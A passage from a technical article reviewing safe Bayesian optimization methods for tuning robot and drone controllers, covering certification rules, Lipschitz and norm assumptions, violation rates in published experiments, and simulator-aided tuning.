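The paper also extends the method to conditions the learner does not choose, called contexts. The model multiplies the kernel over settings by a second kernel over contexts, so results from one condition inform predictions about a similar one. After tuning the drone to fly a circle at 1 metre per second, the learner used those flights to find safe settings for gradually higher speeds. It reached 1.8 metres per second, beyond which no setting met the limit on tracking error. The best settings at that speed were gentler than at 1 metre per second. On an arm, the context could be the speed of the path or the weight of the load. The guarantee requires at least one certified setting for each new context, so it would not cover an arm that suddenly picks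 up something much heavier.

### Gaps that certificates cannot cross

Suppose that stiffness scales from 0.8 to 0.9 make a long tool vibrate into the wall, while 1.0 is steady and tracks best. A learner that starts at 0.6 with a valid L will never run 1.0 because it lacks evidence that 1.0 is safe, even though the engineer can type in 1.0 without passing through 0.85.

With one constraint, the certification rule prevents the search from crossing an unsafe strip. If the clearance at a is at least l(a), every setting within a distance of l(a)/L is safe. These settings form a solid ball around a, and a ball that contains no unsafe setting can't extend across an unsafe strip. More trials at a don't remove this limit, because they only bring l(a) closer to the true clearance. Berkenkamp and colleagues' version without L usually has the same limit, because far from any trial the model's uncertainty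 is large and the lower bound drops below zero.

Sui and colleagues built this limit into their goal. They compare SafeOpt with the best setting in the reachable set, which is the set obtained by applying the certification rule repeatedly from the seed, with the function known to within ε. The best setting overall may lie outside this set, and the trial results would not reveal it.

One response is to supply a safe starting setting on each side of the gap. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) started a simulated test of a machine-tool drive from four safe settings whose position gains ranged from 10 to 90. This approach works only if someone already suspects that a second safe region exists and knows a safe setting in it. Another response, used in GoSafe and its successors, is to risk a trial outside the certified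 region with a backup controller ready to take over.

### When there are more than a few parameters

SafeOpt becomes slow for two reasons as parameters are added: the computer takes longer to choose each trial, and the learner needs more trials.

The computing problem comes from the grid of candidate settings, which has a trillion points for six parameters at a hundred steps each. Finding the expanders is especially slow in the version without L, because for each safe setting the computer has to update the model as if a trial there had given the best plausible result, then check whether any new settings would count as safe.

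Zagorowska and colleagues measured the effect while tuning four gains of an industrial positioning stage. Each movement took only 1.2 seconds to measure, but with a grid, the computing time per trial rose from about 10 seconds to 20 minutes. They stopped that run after 50 trials and more than four hours. Their own version, which searches the continuous range numerically instead of using a grid, completed 100 trials in 37 minutes. The gains it found produced less than half the average position error of those from the manufacturer's automatic tuner, which took only two minutes. The interrupted grid run ended with worse gains than the automatic tuner's.

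In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Particle Swarms for Safe Adaptive Controller Tuning*, Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) had already replaced the grid with a particle swarm, a method known as SafeOptSwarm. A swarm is a set of candidate settings that move through the parameter space, each pulled toward the best point it has found and the best point any of them has found. A conventional swarm would need a robot trial for every candidate at every step. SafeOptSwarm evaluates the moving candidates on the Gaussian process model instead, and the robot runs only the final setting, which must still pass the safety test. They used it to tune a quadrotor's adaptive controller, which adjusts itself during flight. The swarm is a heuristic, so it may miss the most informative setting, and Zagorowska and colleagues note that it needs adjusting to perform well.

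A faster computer doesn't reduce the number of trials. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) notes that SafeOpt may use trials inefficiently because of how it explores. One remedy is to enlarge the safe set only where that might lead to a better controller. GoOSE, which does this, took 18 minutes for its 100 trials on the positioning stage, but the controller gains it found left about a third more error than those from the grid-free SafeOpt, which explored more widely.

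### Adding up the effects of separate gains

Another way to save trials is to assume that the gains act partly independently. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, did this in a method called SafeCtrlBO. The usual squared exponential kernel multiplies the similarities in each parameter, so two settings count as similar only if they are close in every one. An additive kernel also sums them:

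k(a, a′) = λ₁ Σ zⱼ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼ + …

Here zⱼ is the ordinary kernel for gain j alone, the second sum runs over pairs of gains, and the weights λ set how much each kind of term contributes. Suppose two settings of six gains share one value and differ by three length scales in each of the other five. Their correlation is practically zero under the multiplied kernel but about 0.18 under the first sum alone, so a trial at one setting still gives some information about the other.

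A model that sums a separate term for each gain needs less data, but it is accurate only if the gains act separately. On an arm, the right damping depends on the stiffness, so this model would get that pair wrong and could mispredict safety as well as performance. Adding terms for pairs of gains fixes this but requires more data.

SafeCtrlBO also skips the search for expanders. Its first stage runs the most uncertain setting on the edge of the safe set, and its second runs the safe setting whose score has the highest upper confidence bound. This shortcut is exact only if uncertainty keeps growing toward the edge, which may not hold after several trials.

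Wang and colleagues tested the method on an electric motor of the kind that drives a robot joint. Three linked controllers with six gains between them regulated its speed. The trials had to respect a minimum performance, a maximum steady error in speed and a maximum signal energy. They treated only the energy limit as a hard safety constraint, because it protects the hardware from excessive current. They ran each method five times, with 100 trials per run. The table gives the best controller each method found and the total number of times the method broke any of the three limits. StageOpt is a variant of SafeOpt that finishes enlarging the safe set before searching for the best setting.

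| Method | Overshoot (rad/s) | Settling time (s) | Steady error (rad/s) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 11.8 | 0.301 | 0.067 | – |
| SafeOpt with a swarm | 3.3 | 1.721 | 0.417 | 39 |
| StageOpt with a swarm | 6.1 | 0.327 | 0.030 | 61 |
| SafeCtrlBO | 0.96 | 0.284 | 0.037 | 39 |

SafeCtrlBO found the best controller, mainly by removing almost all of the overshoot. The paper's combined scores for the controllers don't match what its own formula gives for the measurements in the table, so the measurements are the better guide. Replacing the search for expanders cut the time per trial from about 48 seconds to 28.

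The 500 trials produced 39 violations. Wang and colleagues report that none broke the hard energy limit and that most broke the performance limit, meaning that the motor responded more sluggishly or overshot more than they wanted. Most occurred in trials meant to explore the edge of the safe set. These violations still matter because the algorithm applies the same certification test to all three limits. The same three methods had no violations on simulated test functions.

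The motor test doesn't show how well additive models scale. Its model included every term up to the product of all six gains, which loses much of the theoretical saving. Even for the simplest additive kernel, the number of trials that the paper proves sufficient to explore the reachable region is found by multiplying together the number of steps for each gain. With five steps for each of the six gains, that is 15,625 trials, while each run had 100.

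## Whether the safety guarantee holds on a real arm

SafeOpt's proof covers only an arm that meets its assumptions, and the engineer has to be sure of them before the first trial. There are five:

- The safe seed really is safe.
- The engineer knows a valid Lipschitz constant L for each safety constraint.
- Each constraint, as a function of the settings, fits the chosen kernel, and its RKHS norm is below a known number B.
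- Large measurement errors are rare.
- The confidence width β is at least as wide as the proof requires.

The seed is the easiest to check because an engineer can run it fifty times before learning starts, but the result holds only for the same path, load and surroundings.

The noise assumption is usually reasonable too. Its standard form requires large errors to be at least as rare as under a bell curve with a known spread R, and any error with a fixed maximum size meets this requirement for some R. Choosing R is difficult on an arm. If a trailing cable snags in one run out of forty and shifts the hand by several centimetres, R has to cover the snag as well as the sensor error of a fraction of a millimetre. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* allows many other kinds of noise but still requires a known RKHS norm.

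### When the Lipschitz constant is wrong

The made-up arm from earlier had a clearance of 3 cm at a stiffness scale of 0.6. With L at 0.2 m per unit, the algorithm certified every setting up to 0.75. If the true constant is 0.5 m per unit, the clearance can fall by 0.5 × 0.15 m = 7.5 cm between 0.6 and 0.75. A certified setting can then break the constraint by 4.5 cm, which means a collision if the constraint is there to keep the arm off a wall. With the correct constant, the algorithm would have stopped at 0.66.

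A guess can easily be that far off near the point where a controller becomes unstable. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an error that is multiplied at every control step by a constant, which makes it shrink toward zero if the constant is 0.9999 and grow without limit if it is 1.0001. At a thousand steps per second, a 1 cm error becomes about 0.4 cm after ten seconds with the first constant and 2.7 cm with the second. After a minute, the growing error would be about 4 m if nothing stopped the hand. An engineer who estimates L from trials well inside the stable region sees no sign of this change in the data.

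### The formula for β

The remaining assumptions concern the confidence width β. The version of the formula that a computer can evaluate most easily is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ) / δ))

B is the upper bound on the RKHS norm, and R is the spread of the noise. λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, and K is its matrix of kernel values between past trials. The determinant, det, grows as the trials cover new settings. δ is the acceptable probability that the true function ever leaves the bounds, at any setting in any trial. The earlier version used γ, which is harder to calculate.

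For the made-up arm's first three trials, with a noise level of 0.1 and δ at 0.01, the second term is 5.9. Even if B were only 1, β would be 6.9, more than three times the constant of 2 used in the drone flights.

The size of β depends partly on which theorem the engineer uses. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares three bounds on a safe-control benchmark. The oldest, the source of the formula above, gave the lowest success rate, and the paper's own bound gave the highest once there was plenty of data. Controller tuning has few trials, so it would gain little from that improvement.

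The norm itself comes from the kernel. A Gaussian process builds functions by adding up copies of the kernel, each a smooth bump centred on some setting aᵢ with a weight wᵢ:

g(a) = Σ wᵢ k(a, aᵢ), with ‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ).

If s is 1, a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A function with a sharp edge needs large bumps that partly cancel, so its norm is much larger. The norm also depends on the kernel, so it changes with the length scale even though the arm is the same.

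### Guesses in place of the proof

In practice, programmers replace the formula with a constant. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had done something similar. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2, GoSafe used 3, and Sukhija and colleagues, who ran the Franka arm near a wall, used 4. These constants may be large enough, but the proof no longer shows that they are.

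Part of the reason is that the proven values are often so wide that the search hardly moves. The deeper problem is choosing B, the bound on the norm. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as an energy dominated by rapid variation. They found none that turns realistic knowledge about a machine into a number, and they call it impossible at present to bound the norm reliably from established engineering knowledge.

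Trials don't solve this either, because a finite set of measurements generally gives only an underestimate of the norm, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains. In the made-up example, the curve that the model fits to the first three scores has a norm of 0.86. Adding the crash at 1.2, with its score of −0.9, raises the norm to 1.30. Nothing in the first three trials indicated the larger value, which appeared only after the arm hit the wall. The same problem applies to a model of the safety constraint.

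### How often the guesses fail

Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect of these guesses on 100 random functions of one parameter, each with a norm of exactly 10. They set the safety limit slightly below each function's average, so much of the range was unsafe. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run. In the table, a final performance of 100% means the function's best score, and 0% means a score at the safety limit. The last row is LoSBO, their method, which does not use β for safety.

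| Method | Runs with a violation | Same, on the worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

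The 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 with the constant, and the 1,338 with the low bound, come from the worst of the 100 functions. On average, about one run in 25 was unsafe with the constant. That average offers little reassurance to an engineer, who has one arm and can't tell in advance whether it behaves like a typical function or the worst one. The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function that meets the assumptions, so the average violation rate of 0.86% for B = 2.5 doesn't show that it held, even though the formula was set to allow violations in at most 1% of runs.

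A separate check without any search showed a similar spread. It used random data sets from each of 100 functions to test whether bounds with β = 2 contained the whole function. The bounds failed for an average of 2,727 out of 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882, which means they almost always held for some functions and mostly failed for others.

None of these functions came from a robot, so the percentages don't predict how often an arm would hit something. But they do show that a constant can work on one problem and fail badly on another that looks just as ordinary.

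A correct β doesn't make the search safe if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the model's length scale four times too long, the model extrapolated each result too far. On the worst function, 943 of 10,000 runs had violations, even though β came from the formula with the true norm. Stenger and colleagues report that many safe-tuning studies fix the length scale and other kernel settings before learning starts, but that it is not always clear how to choose these settings for an unknown objective. In one of the studies they cite, a wrong choice led to violations on a race car.

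### Why a very large bound doesn't help

The three middle rows of the table use Fiedler and colleagues' Real-β-SafeOpt, which is ordinary SafeOpt with β calculated from the formula. It had no violations when B was correct or too high, but it has run only on artificial functions. It still needs B, a Lipschitz constant, a bound on the noise and the right kernel.

Only a low B is dangerous, but a higher B makes runs more likely to never start exploring. In the table, 30% of runs never started even when B was the exact norm, and 68% never started when B was twice the norm.

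The version of SafeOpt without L shows why. In the earlier example, the seed at 0.6 had a clearance of 3 cm, and a β of 2 certified the settings from about 0.51 to 0.69. Ignoring the noise term, a bound of B = 10 gives a β of 10, which certifies only 0.58 to 0.62. If the stiffness scale moves in steps of 0.05, that range contains no new setting, so the learner can run only the seed. Repeating the seed doesn't help, because the uncertainty that matters is at the neighbouring settings, which the learner isn't allowed to try.

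It is also unclear what counts as an enormous norm. An engineer can tell that a contact force of 10,000 newtons is absurd, but not whether a norm of 20 is cautious or reckless.

### Relying on a slope and a noise limit

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, point out that nobody can prove the assumptions behind a safe learner, so the engineer at least has to be able to judge whether they are realistic. Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, or LoSBO, which Fiedler and colleagues propose as their main remedy, follows this principle. It needs a safe seed, a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. If a trial at setting a returns the measurement y, the algorithm certifies every setting a′ for which

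y − E − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0.

The proof is that the true value at a is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance from a to a′. If the made-up arm's sensor reads 3.5 cm at a setting of 0.6 and is never wrong by more than 0.5 cm, the true clearance is at least 3 cm, and an L of 0.2 again certifies settings up to 0.75. When L and E are valid, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

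LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process, but only to choose which certified setting to run next. A poor β, length scale or kernel can waste trials but can't cause a violation, so the engineer can adjust them during the search. However, SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best reachable setting no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some functions, although they found none in their tests.

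E also affects false alarms. Near the edge of the safe set, a sensor error can produce a reading below the limit when the true value is above it, and an automatic monitor may then stop the arm unnecessarily. In their experiments, they therefore set E to twice the largest possible error. On the made-up arm, this would reduce the highest certified setting from 0.75 to 0.725.

LoSBO's good results in the table depend on information that no engineer has. The constant L for each artificial function was the function's steepest slope, calculated from the function itself, plus 10%. No test used a constant that was too low. If the true L on an arm is 0.5 and the engineer enters 0.2, LoSBO certifies the same dangerous setting as SafeOpt, with the same possible violation of 4.5 cm.

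Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Learning the constant from trials is circular, because those trials already have to be safe. Stenger and colleagues agree that the constant isn't trivial to find and suggest using a sensitivity analysis or a simulator. Fiedler and colleagues concede in the journal version of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that a bound with a wide margin can also stop the search.

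L is still the better number to depend on because it has a physical meaning, centimetres of clearance lost per unit of stiffness. Engineers can discuss whether 0.2 is plausible, but they would have no similar basis for judging the norm. The limit E is as easy to interpret as L, but a snagging cable can violate it, just as it can violate R.

Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own L and E, and required every setting to satisfy all of them. They used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car, which they describe as the first real-world use of a LoSBO-type method. They based the Lipschitz constants on expert knowledge and simulation. Two tuning runs, of 15 and 13 iterations, produced no constraint violations. The car stayed on the track and its steering improved. These results are encouraging, but 28 iterations on a car are little evidence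 that the guarantee holds on a robot arm.

LoSBO also uses the grid of candidate settings that makes SafeOpt slow. Its safe set is a collection of balls, one around each setting tried, so a variant called LoS-GP-UCB can search each ball separately for the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, without a grid. The tests of LoS-GP-UCB used only artificial and benchmark functions.

### Estimating the norm from trials

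*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but tries to learn it. The fitted curve's norm is usually too low, so a neural network predicts the true norm from that value and from how densely the trials cover the range. The algorithm then generates thousands of random functions that match all the trials so far to within the noise but vary freely elsewhere. If the network's prediction is below the average norm of these functions plus a statistical margin, the algorithm generates more functions and, if the prediction is still too low, multiplies it by a safety factor.

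The estimate is very cautious early in a search. In one of the paper's illustrations, the true norm was 1, and the algorithm required a bound of at least 5.71 after five samples, 2.96 after twenty and 1.71 after fifty. An arm limited to fifty trials would run most of them with a bound well above the true norm.

PACSBO assumes that its random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real function. This assumption can fail when the real function is very uneven and there are few samples, which is the dangerous case on an arm that starts shaking abruptly. The 2024 paper also left the safety proof for the whole search to future work.

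Tokmak and colleagues gave that proof in 2025 with a revised method. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, sorts them by norm and picks one with a norm near the largest. With the settings in their experiments, it can ignore roughly the 8% with the largest norms. It needs no separate Lipschitz constant, because a bound on the norm limits how fast the function can change.

The resulting guarantee allows a safety violation in about one tuning run in nine. The theorem gives a probability of (1 − γ)(1 − δ) that the whole run is safe, where γ is the allowed chance of underestimating the norm. With the paper's values of γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this probability is 89%, and the theorem itself holds with 99% confidence.

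The theorem also assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. In other words, the arm's function has to be typical of those the computer generates. The paper acknowledges that nobody has access to the distribution that nature uses, and that the assumption amounts to prior knowledge about the function. In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the promised rate, but those functions also came from random sums of kernels, so the test favored the method.

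They also estimate the norm separately in small regions around each trial. The sharpest changes probably lie in the unsafe region, where the learner never goes, so a single norm for the entire range would make it too cautious. On an arm, local estimates help unless the sharp change lies just beyond the last safe trial. For example, an estimate based on smooth behaviour at a setting of 1.0 could miss shaking that begins at 1.1.

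On an artificial function with a norm of 5, the revised 2025 method found the best setting without a violation. SafeOpt failed to find it in the allotted trials when given a norm bound of 25, and ran unsafe settings when given a bound of 1. The revised method also stayed safe on six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters. The only hardware tested was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal bar to keep a hinged rod balanced upright. PACSBO had tuned two gains on the pendulum with 15 samples and no failure, and the revised method tuned them over 30 iterations without a violation. A fallen rod is a mild failure, and neither paper includes a test on a robot arm.

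Later work still depends on assumptions. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derives its safety bounds from a sampling method but still needs a safe seed. Its theorem covers each trial separately, so the risk adds up over a run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again assumes B is known, but uses it to limit how far the real machine may differ from a prior model, such as a simulator. This gives B a clearer meaning, but the engineer has to quantify the sim-to-real gap.

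### Cautious behaviour without a guarantee

Practitioners can reply that the guesses have mostly worked. For example, none of the first 30 drone flights by Berkenkamp and colleagues was unsafe. Stenger and colleagues write that constant values of β often invalidate the guarantees but may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour. Menn and colleagues accept that such guesses may work well in practice, although they believe every earlier application of safe Bayesian optimization skipped the norm bound.

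The choice of kernel probably explains part of this success. Stenger and colleagues found that safe-tuning studies most often use a fairly rough Matérn kernel with a short length scale, which makes the learner take small steps even when β is small. On the made-up arm, the learner certifies settings within 0.024 of the seed when β is 2 and the length scale is 0.05, compared with 0.029 when β is 6.9 and the length scale is 0.2. The guessed β of 2 therefore gives the more careful search, as long as the short length scale suits the arm.

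Fiedler and colleagues agree that a constant can be useful, but they don't accept that it makes the search safe in SafeOpt's original sense. If an engineer finds the constant by trying values until the violations stop, the arm has already violated its safety constraints during tuning. An engineer who copies the constant from an earlier paper has no grounds for assuming it will work on the new arm.

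How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure could do. A constant β is a sensible choice when the worst outcome is a scratched gripper and an afternoon of lost work. If a person's hand is within reach of the arm, the engineer needs a separate safeguard that works even if the model is wrong.

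## Using a simulator to narrow the ranges before hardware trials

Before an arm runs its first trial, the engineer has to choose a safe seed, a range of settings, a kernel and, for some methods, a Lipschitz constant. A simulator is an obvious place to look for them, because a simulated arm can hit a wall a thousand times at no cost. The difficulty is the sim-to-real gap. If f(a) is the score on the arm, the simulator returns

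f_sim(a) = f(a) + f_gap(a)

and nobody knows f_gap in advance. Each safety constraint has its own gap, so a simulator that predicts tracking error well may still predict contact forces badly.

### What a simulator can supply

The made-up arm described earlier shakes and hits the wall at stiffness scales above 1.1. Suppose its simulator treats the motors as responding instantly, so the simulated arm never shakes. The harm from this error depends on what the engineer takes from the simulator.

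An engineer who only wants a first safe controller might pick a setting that keeps plenty of clearance in simulation. If the simulator is wrong about that setting, the first hardware trial will violate the safety constraint, with no earlier data to warn of it. One protection is to look for a controller that is safe across a family of possible machines. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a cautious policy that must meet the constraint on every machine whose motion differs from the simulator's by at most a known amount u. They tested this on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within its safety limit on average and roughly doubled its starting score. The engineer still has to know u, and a snagged cable could change an arm's motion by more than that.

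A simulator can also narrow the range of the search. If settings below 0.5 let the simulated hand sag off its path, the engineer can search from 0.5 to 1.2 instead of from 0 to 1.2. Leaving dangerous settings in the range can cause a collision, which is worse than the performance lost by mistakenly excluding good ones. The simulator without motor delay gives no reason to exclude the dangerous settings above 1.1.

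The engineer can also use the simulator to choose the learner's own settings. They can run hundreds of stiffness values, then use the steepest change in clearance as the Lipschitz constant L, or fit the kernel's length scale to the results. Because the simulated arm never shakes, its clearance changes gently everywhere, so L comes out too small and the length scale too long. Both errors make the learner take larger steps on the real arm than it should. If the engineer thinks to vary the motor delay, repeating the simulations with several delays and keeping the steepest slope would give a safer estimate.

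The simulator can also give the Gaussian process a prior guess. The models so far started from a guess of zero everywhere. If m(a) is the simulated value instead, the prediction becomes

μₙ(a) = m(a) + kₙ(a) (Kₙ + η²I)⁻¹ (Yₙ − mₙ)

where mₙ lists the simulated values at the settings already tried on the arm. The model now has to learn only the gap between simulation and reality.

This saves trials, but it makes safety certificates depend on how accurate the engineer assumes the simulator is. In the earlier example, a single trial at 0.6 with a clearance of 3 cm certified settings up to about 0.69. Now suppose the simulator predicts a clearance of 4 cm at 0.6 and 5 cm at 1.2, and the engineer assumes that the gap between simulated and real clearance is typically about 1.5 cm. The trial at 0.6 shows a gap of 1 cm there but provides almost no information about the gap at 1.2, so the model still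 predicts 5 cm at 1.2, with an uncertainty of 1.5 cm. With β at 2, the lower bound is 2 cm, and the algorithm certifies a setting that drives the hand into the wall. If the engineer had assumed a typical gap of 3 cm, the lower bound would have been −1 cm and the algorithm would not have certified the setting.

The same mechanism can be useful when the simulator is accurate. A search that expands outward from its starting settings can't cross a strip of unsafe ones, but the simulator provides evidence about the settings on the other side.

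Finally, a simulator can produce a library of finished policies, so the robot only has to choose among them. If the simulator is badly wrong, the library may contain nothing that works on the real robot, or the robot may choose a policy because of a safety score that holds only in simulation.

### Choosing between a simulated trial and a real one

An engineer can start in the simulator and then switch permanently to the arm, but it is hard to know when to switch. *Virtual vs. Real* (Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that chooses before each trial whether to use the simulator or the machine.

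Their model treats the real score as the simulated score plus an error. Each trial gets a label δ, which is 0 for a simulation and 1 for a real trial, and the kernel is

k((a, δ), (a′, δ′)) = k_sim(a, a′) + δδ′ k_err(a, a′).

Two real trials share both k_sim and k_err, but a simulated trial and a real one share only k_sim, because the product δδ′ is then zero. Simulating a setting therefore reduces the uncertainty about its real score, but never below the uncertainty from k_err, which only real trials can reduce.

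The algorithm keeps a probability for each setting that it is the best one on the real machine. The entropy H of these probabilities is high when they are spread over many settings and low when they concentrate on one. The next trial is the setting a and the source i (simulator or machine) with the largest value of

E[ΔHᵢ(a)] / tᵢ

where ΔHᵢ(a) is the reduction in entropy from the trial and tᵢ is its cost, such as the time it takes. If a real trial takes thirty times as long as a simulation, the algorithm runs one only when it expects more than thirty times as much information.

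Marco and colleagues used both simulations and real trials to tune the controller of a motor-driven cart that balances a pole. The algorithm tuned two parameters, from which a standard design method calculated the controller's four gains. A simulation took 1 second and a real trial took 30 seconds. In one run, the algorithm ran nine simulations before its first real trial, then three more before its second and last real trial.

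Over ten runs, the method averaged 2.7 real trials and 11.9 simulated ones, compared with 3.5 real trials for the same search without a simulator. That saves less than one real trial per run, and only about 12 seconds in total. The bigger improvement was that every run with the simulator found a controller that kept the pole up, whereas four of the ten runs without it failed to. The researchers chose the kernel's settings from some initial experiments, which these averages presumably leave out.

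The method has no safety constraint. If a controller became unstable, it received a fixed bad score and a nominal controller took over. The model also assumed that untried settings were unstable, so simulations could map much of the unstable region before the cart moved. But the formula assigns the same cost t to every real trial. On an arm, a trial that might break a gearbox would have the same cost as a gentle one, and the algorithm would run it if the result looked informative enough.

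### A Franka arm that 200 simulations could not tune

*Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (He, von Rohr and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of kernel on a Franka arm balancing a pole. The arm had to make the tip of the pole trace a figure of eight in 20 seconds. A fixed controller kept the pole upright, and the learner tuned 24 numbers that shaped an extra acceleration of the hand. All 24 started at zero, so in the first trial the arm held the pole in place.

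Searching the full range of all 24 parameters would take far too many trials, so the method improves its current setting step by step. It estimates the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and takes a step once there is 95% confidence that the step will improve the real score. Each round begins in the simulator. When further simulations would barely reduce the uncertainty about the gradient, the method switches to the arm.

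The table shows how many real trials it took, on average, to reach a given share of the maximum possible improvement, over five runs with the simulator and five without.

| Share of possible improvement | Without the simulator | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 2 |
| 50% | 90 | 26 |
| 80% | 132 | 58 |
| 90% | 175 | 117 |

The simulator helped most at the start. Going from 80% to 90% took more real trials with the simulator (59) than without it (43). After about eight steps, the algorithm also ran far fewer simulations. He et al. attribute this to the flatter slope near a good setting, where a biased simulator can no longer show which direction improves performance.

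They also tuned the policy using 200 simulated trials and no real ones. On the arm, this policy did not track the path well enough, even though they describe their simulator as sophisticated. For this task, the simulator was useful for finding early directions but not for producing a finished controller.

The two studies made very different assumptions about how far to trust a simulator. Under each paper's kernel settings, the simulator could explain about 4% of the initial variance in the real score for the cart and about 94% for the Franka arm. The researchers fixed these settings before learning started in both studies. A poor choice wastes trials in this kind of tuning, but in a safety model it would determine which controller settings the algorithm certifies as safe, as the 1.5 cm and 3 cm gaps did above.

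Like the cart experiment, this one had no safety constraint, and He and colleagues leave constraints to future work. They have 95% confidence that each step improves the score. That doesn't cover the trials the arm runs to find the step's direction, and a setting that tracks the path better may still overload a joint.

### Choosing from a library of simulated policies

Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *SafeAPT*, used the simulator for safety as well as performance. A Kuka arm had to slide an ice-hockey puck to a target by hitting it with a stick. For safety, the puck had to stay at least 10 cm from the edge of the table. Each stroke was a list of 119 numbers, so they built a library of strokes in simulation and let the robot choose from it.

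The library has one slot for each small area of the table. To fill it, the algorithm takes an existing stroke, changes it slightly at random and simulates it at several friction values between 0.4 and 0.7. It records where the puck lands on average and how close it comes to the edge in the worst case. The new stroke goes into the slot for its landing place if that slot is empty or holds a less safe stroke. The finished library contains the safest stroke found for each part of the table, and it still works if someone moves the target.

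On the real robot, one Gaussian process predicts the score of each stroke and another predicts its safety. Both use the simulated values as their prior guess and learn from real trials how the puck behaves differently. The robot then runs the stroke with the highest expected improvement among those that satisfy

μ(a) − κσ(a) ≥ λ

where μ and σ come from the safety model, λ is the required safety score and κ sets the level of caution, as β does in SafeOpt. The method needs no safe seed from the real robot, because the simulated safety scores take its place.

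Kaushik and colleagues ran each of four methods eight times on the real arm, with 15 trials per run. The target was only 10 cm from the safety boundary. The highest possible score in the table is 1.

| Method | Best score before any violation | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.97 | 0 |
| SafeAPT without learning safety from real trials | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| SafeAPT with a library from a single simulated condition | 0.79 | 3.0 |
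| Constrained search over all 119 numbers | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The second row tests whether simulated safety scores hold on the real robot. The library already held the safest strokes found across the whole range of friction, yet about 29% of real trials were violations when the robot relied only on those scores. Updating the safety model after each trial eliminated the violations. The third row shows that real data didn't make up for a library built under one simulated condition.

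SafeAPT could still cause a violation, although it had none in 120 real trials. It had about one violation in 300 trials in a simulated version of the hockey task, and about five in 300 in another simulated task, where a four-jointed arm had to keep away from marked regions.

These violations also concern the puck rather than the arm. The safety score didn't include joint loads or contact forces, so a stroke that strained the wrist would have counted as safe if the puck stopped in the right place. The main unknown in the simulation was a single number, the friction under the puck, whereas an arm that presses a tool against metal depends on several quantities that are harder to simulate.

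### Correcting the simulator with real trials

In 2018, sim-to-real work on arms relied heavily on domain randomization, which trains a policy across many simulations with randomly varied friction, damping, masses and positions, in the hope that a policy able to handle all of them will also handle reality. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues showed in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) that widening the variation can hinder training. In a simulated drawer-opening task, a policy learned to open the drawer when the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm. At 10 cm, it learned to reach the handle but never opened the drawer. In a task where the robot swings a peg on a rope into a hole, wide variation produced pegs too big for the hole and ropes too short to reach it.

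Their method, SimOpt, uses real trials to correct the simulator. Let ξ stand for the simulator's physical parameters and pᵢ(ξ) for the distribution from which round i draws them. Each round trains a policy on simulations drawn from pᵢ, runs it a few times on the robot, and then runs the same policy in thousands of simulations. The next distribution, pᵢ₊₁, is the one that

minimises E[D(simulated run, real run)] subject to KL(pᵢ₊₁ ‖ pᵢ) ≤ ε.

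D measures how much the two runs differ, and the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The limit ε keeps the change small because the policy was trained on the old distribution and may behave unpredictably far from it.

For the peg task, an ABB Yumi arm ran three real trials per round. Its first policy missed the hole, but after two rounds the arm succeeded in 90% of 20 test trials. A Franka Panda arm opened a drawer in all 20 tests after one round of three real trials.

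Before the correction, the Panda tilted its gripper and pushed up on the drawer handle with one finger, so hard that the fingers began to open. Nothing broke, because the gripper's force was limited and the fingers yielded first. The simulator had started with almost no friction on the handle, averaging 0.001, and the correction raised the average to 2.13.

SimOpt has no safety constraint, and the real trials used to correct the simulator must run a policy trained before that correction. Its discrepancy measure, D, compares joint angles and the position of the peg or handle, but not forces. A corrected simulator could therefore reproduce the arm's movement accurately and still be wrong about how hard it pushes, so matching the movement isn't enough to set a force limit from the simulator.

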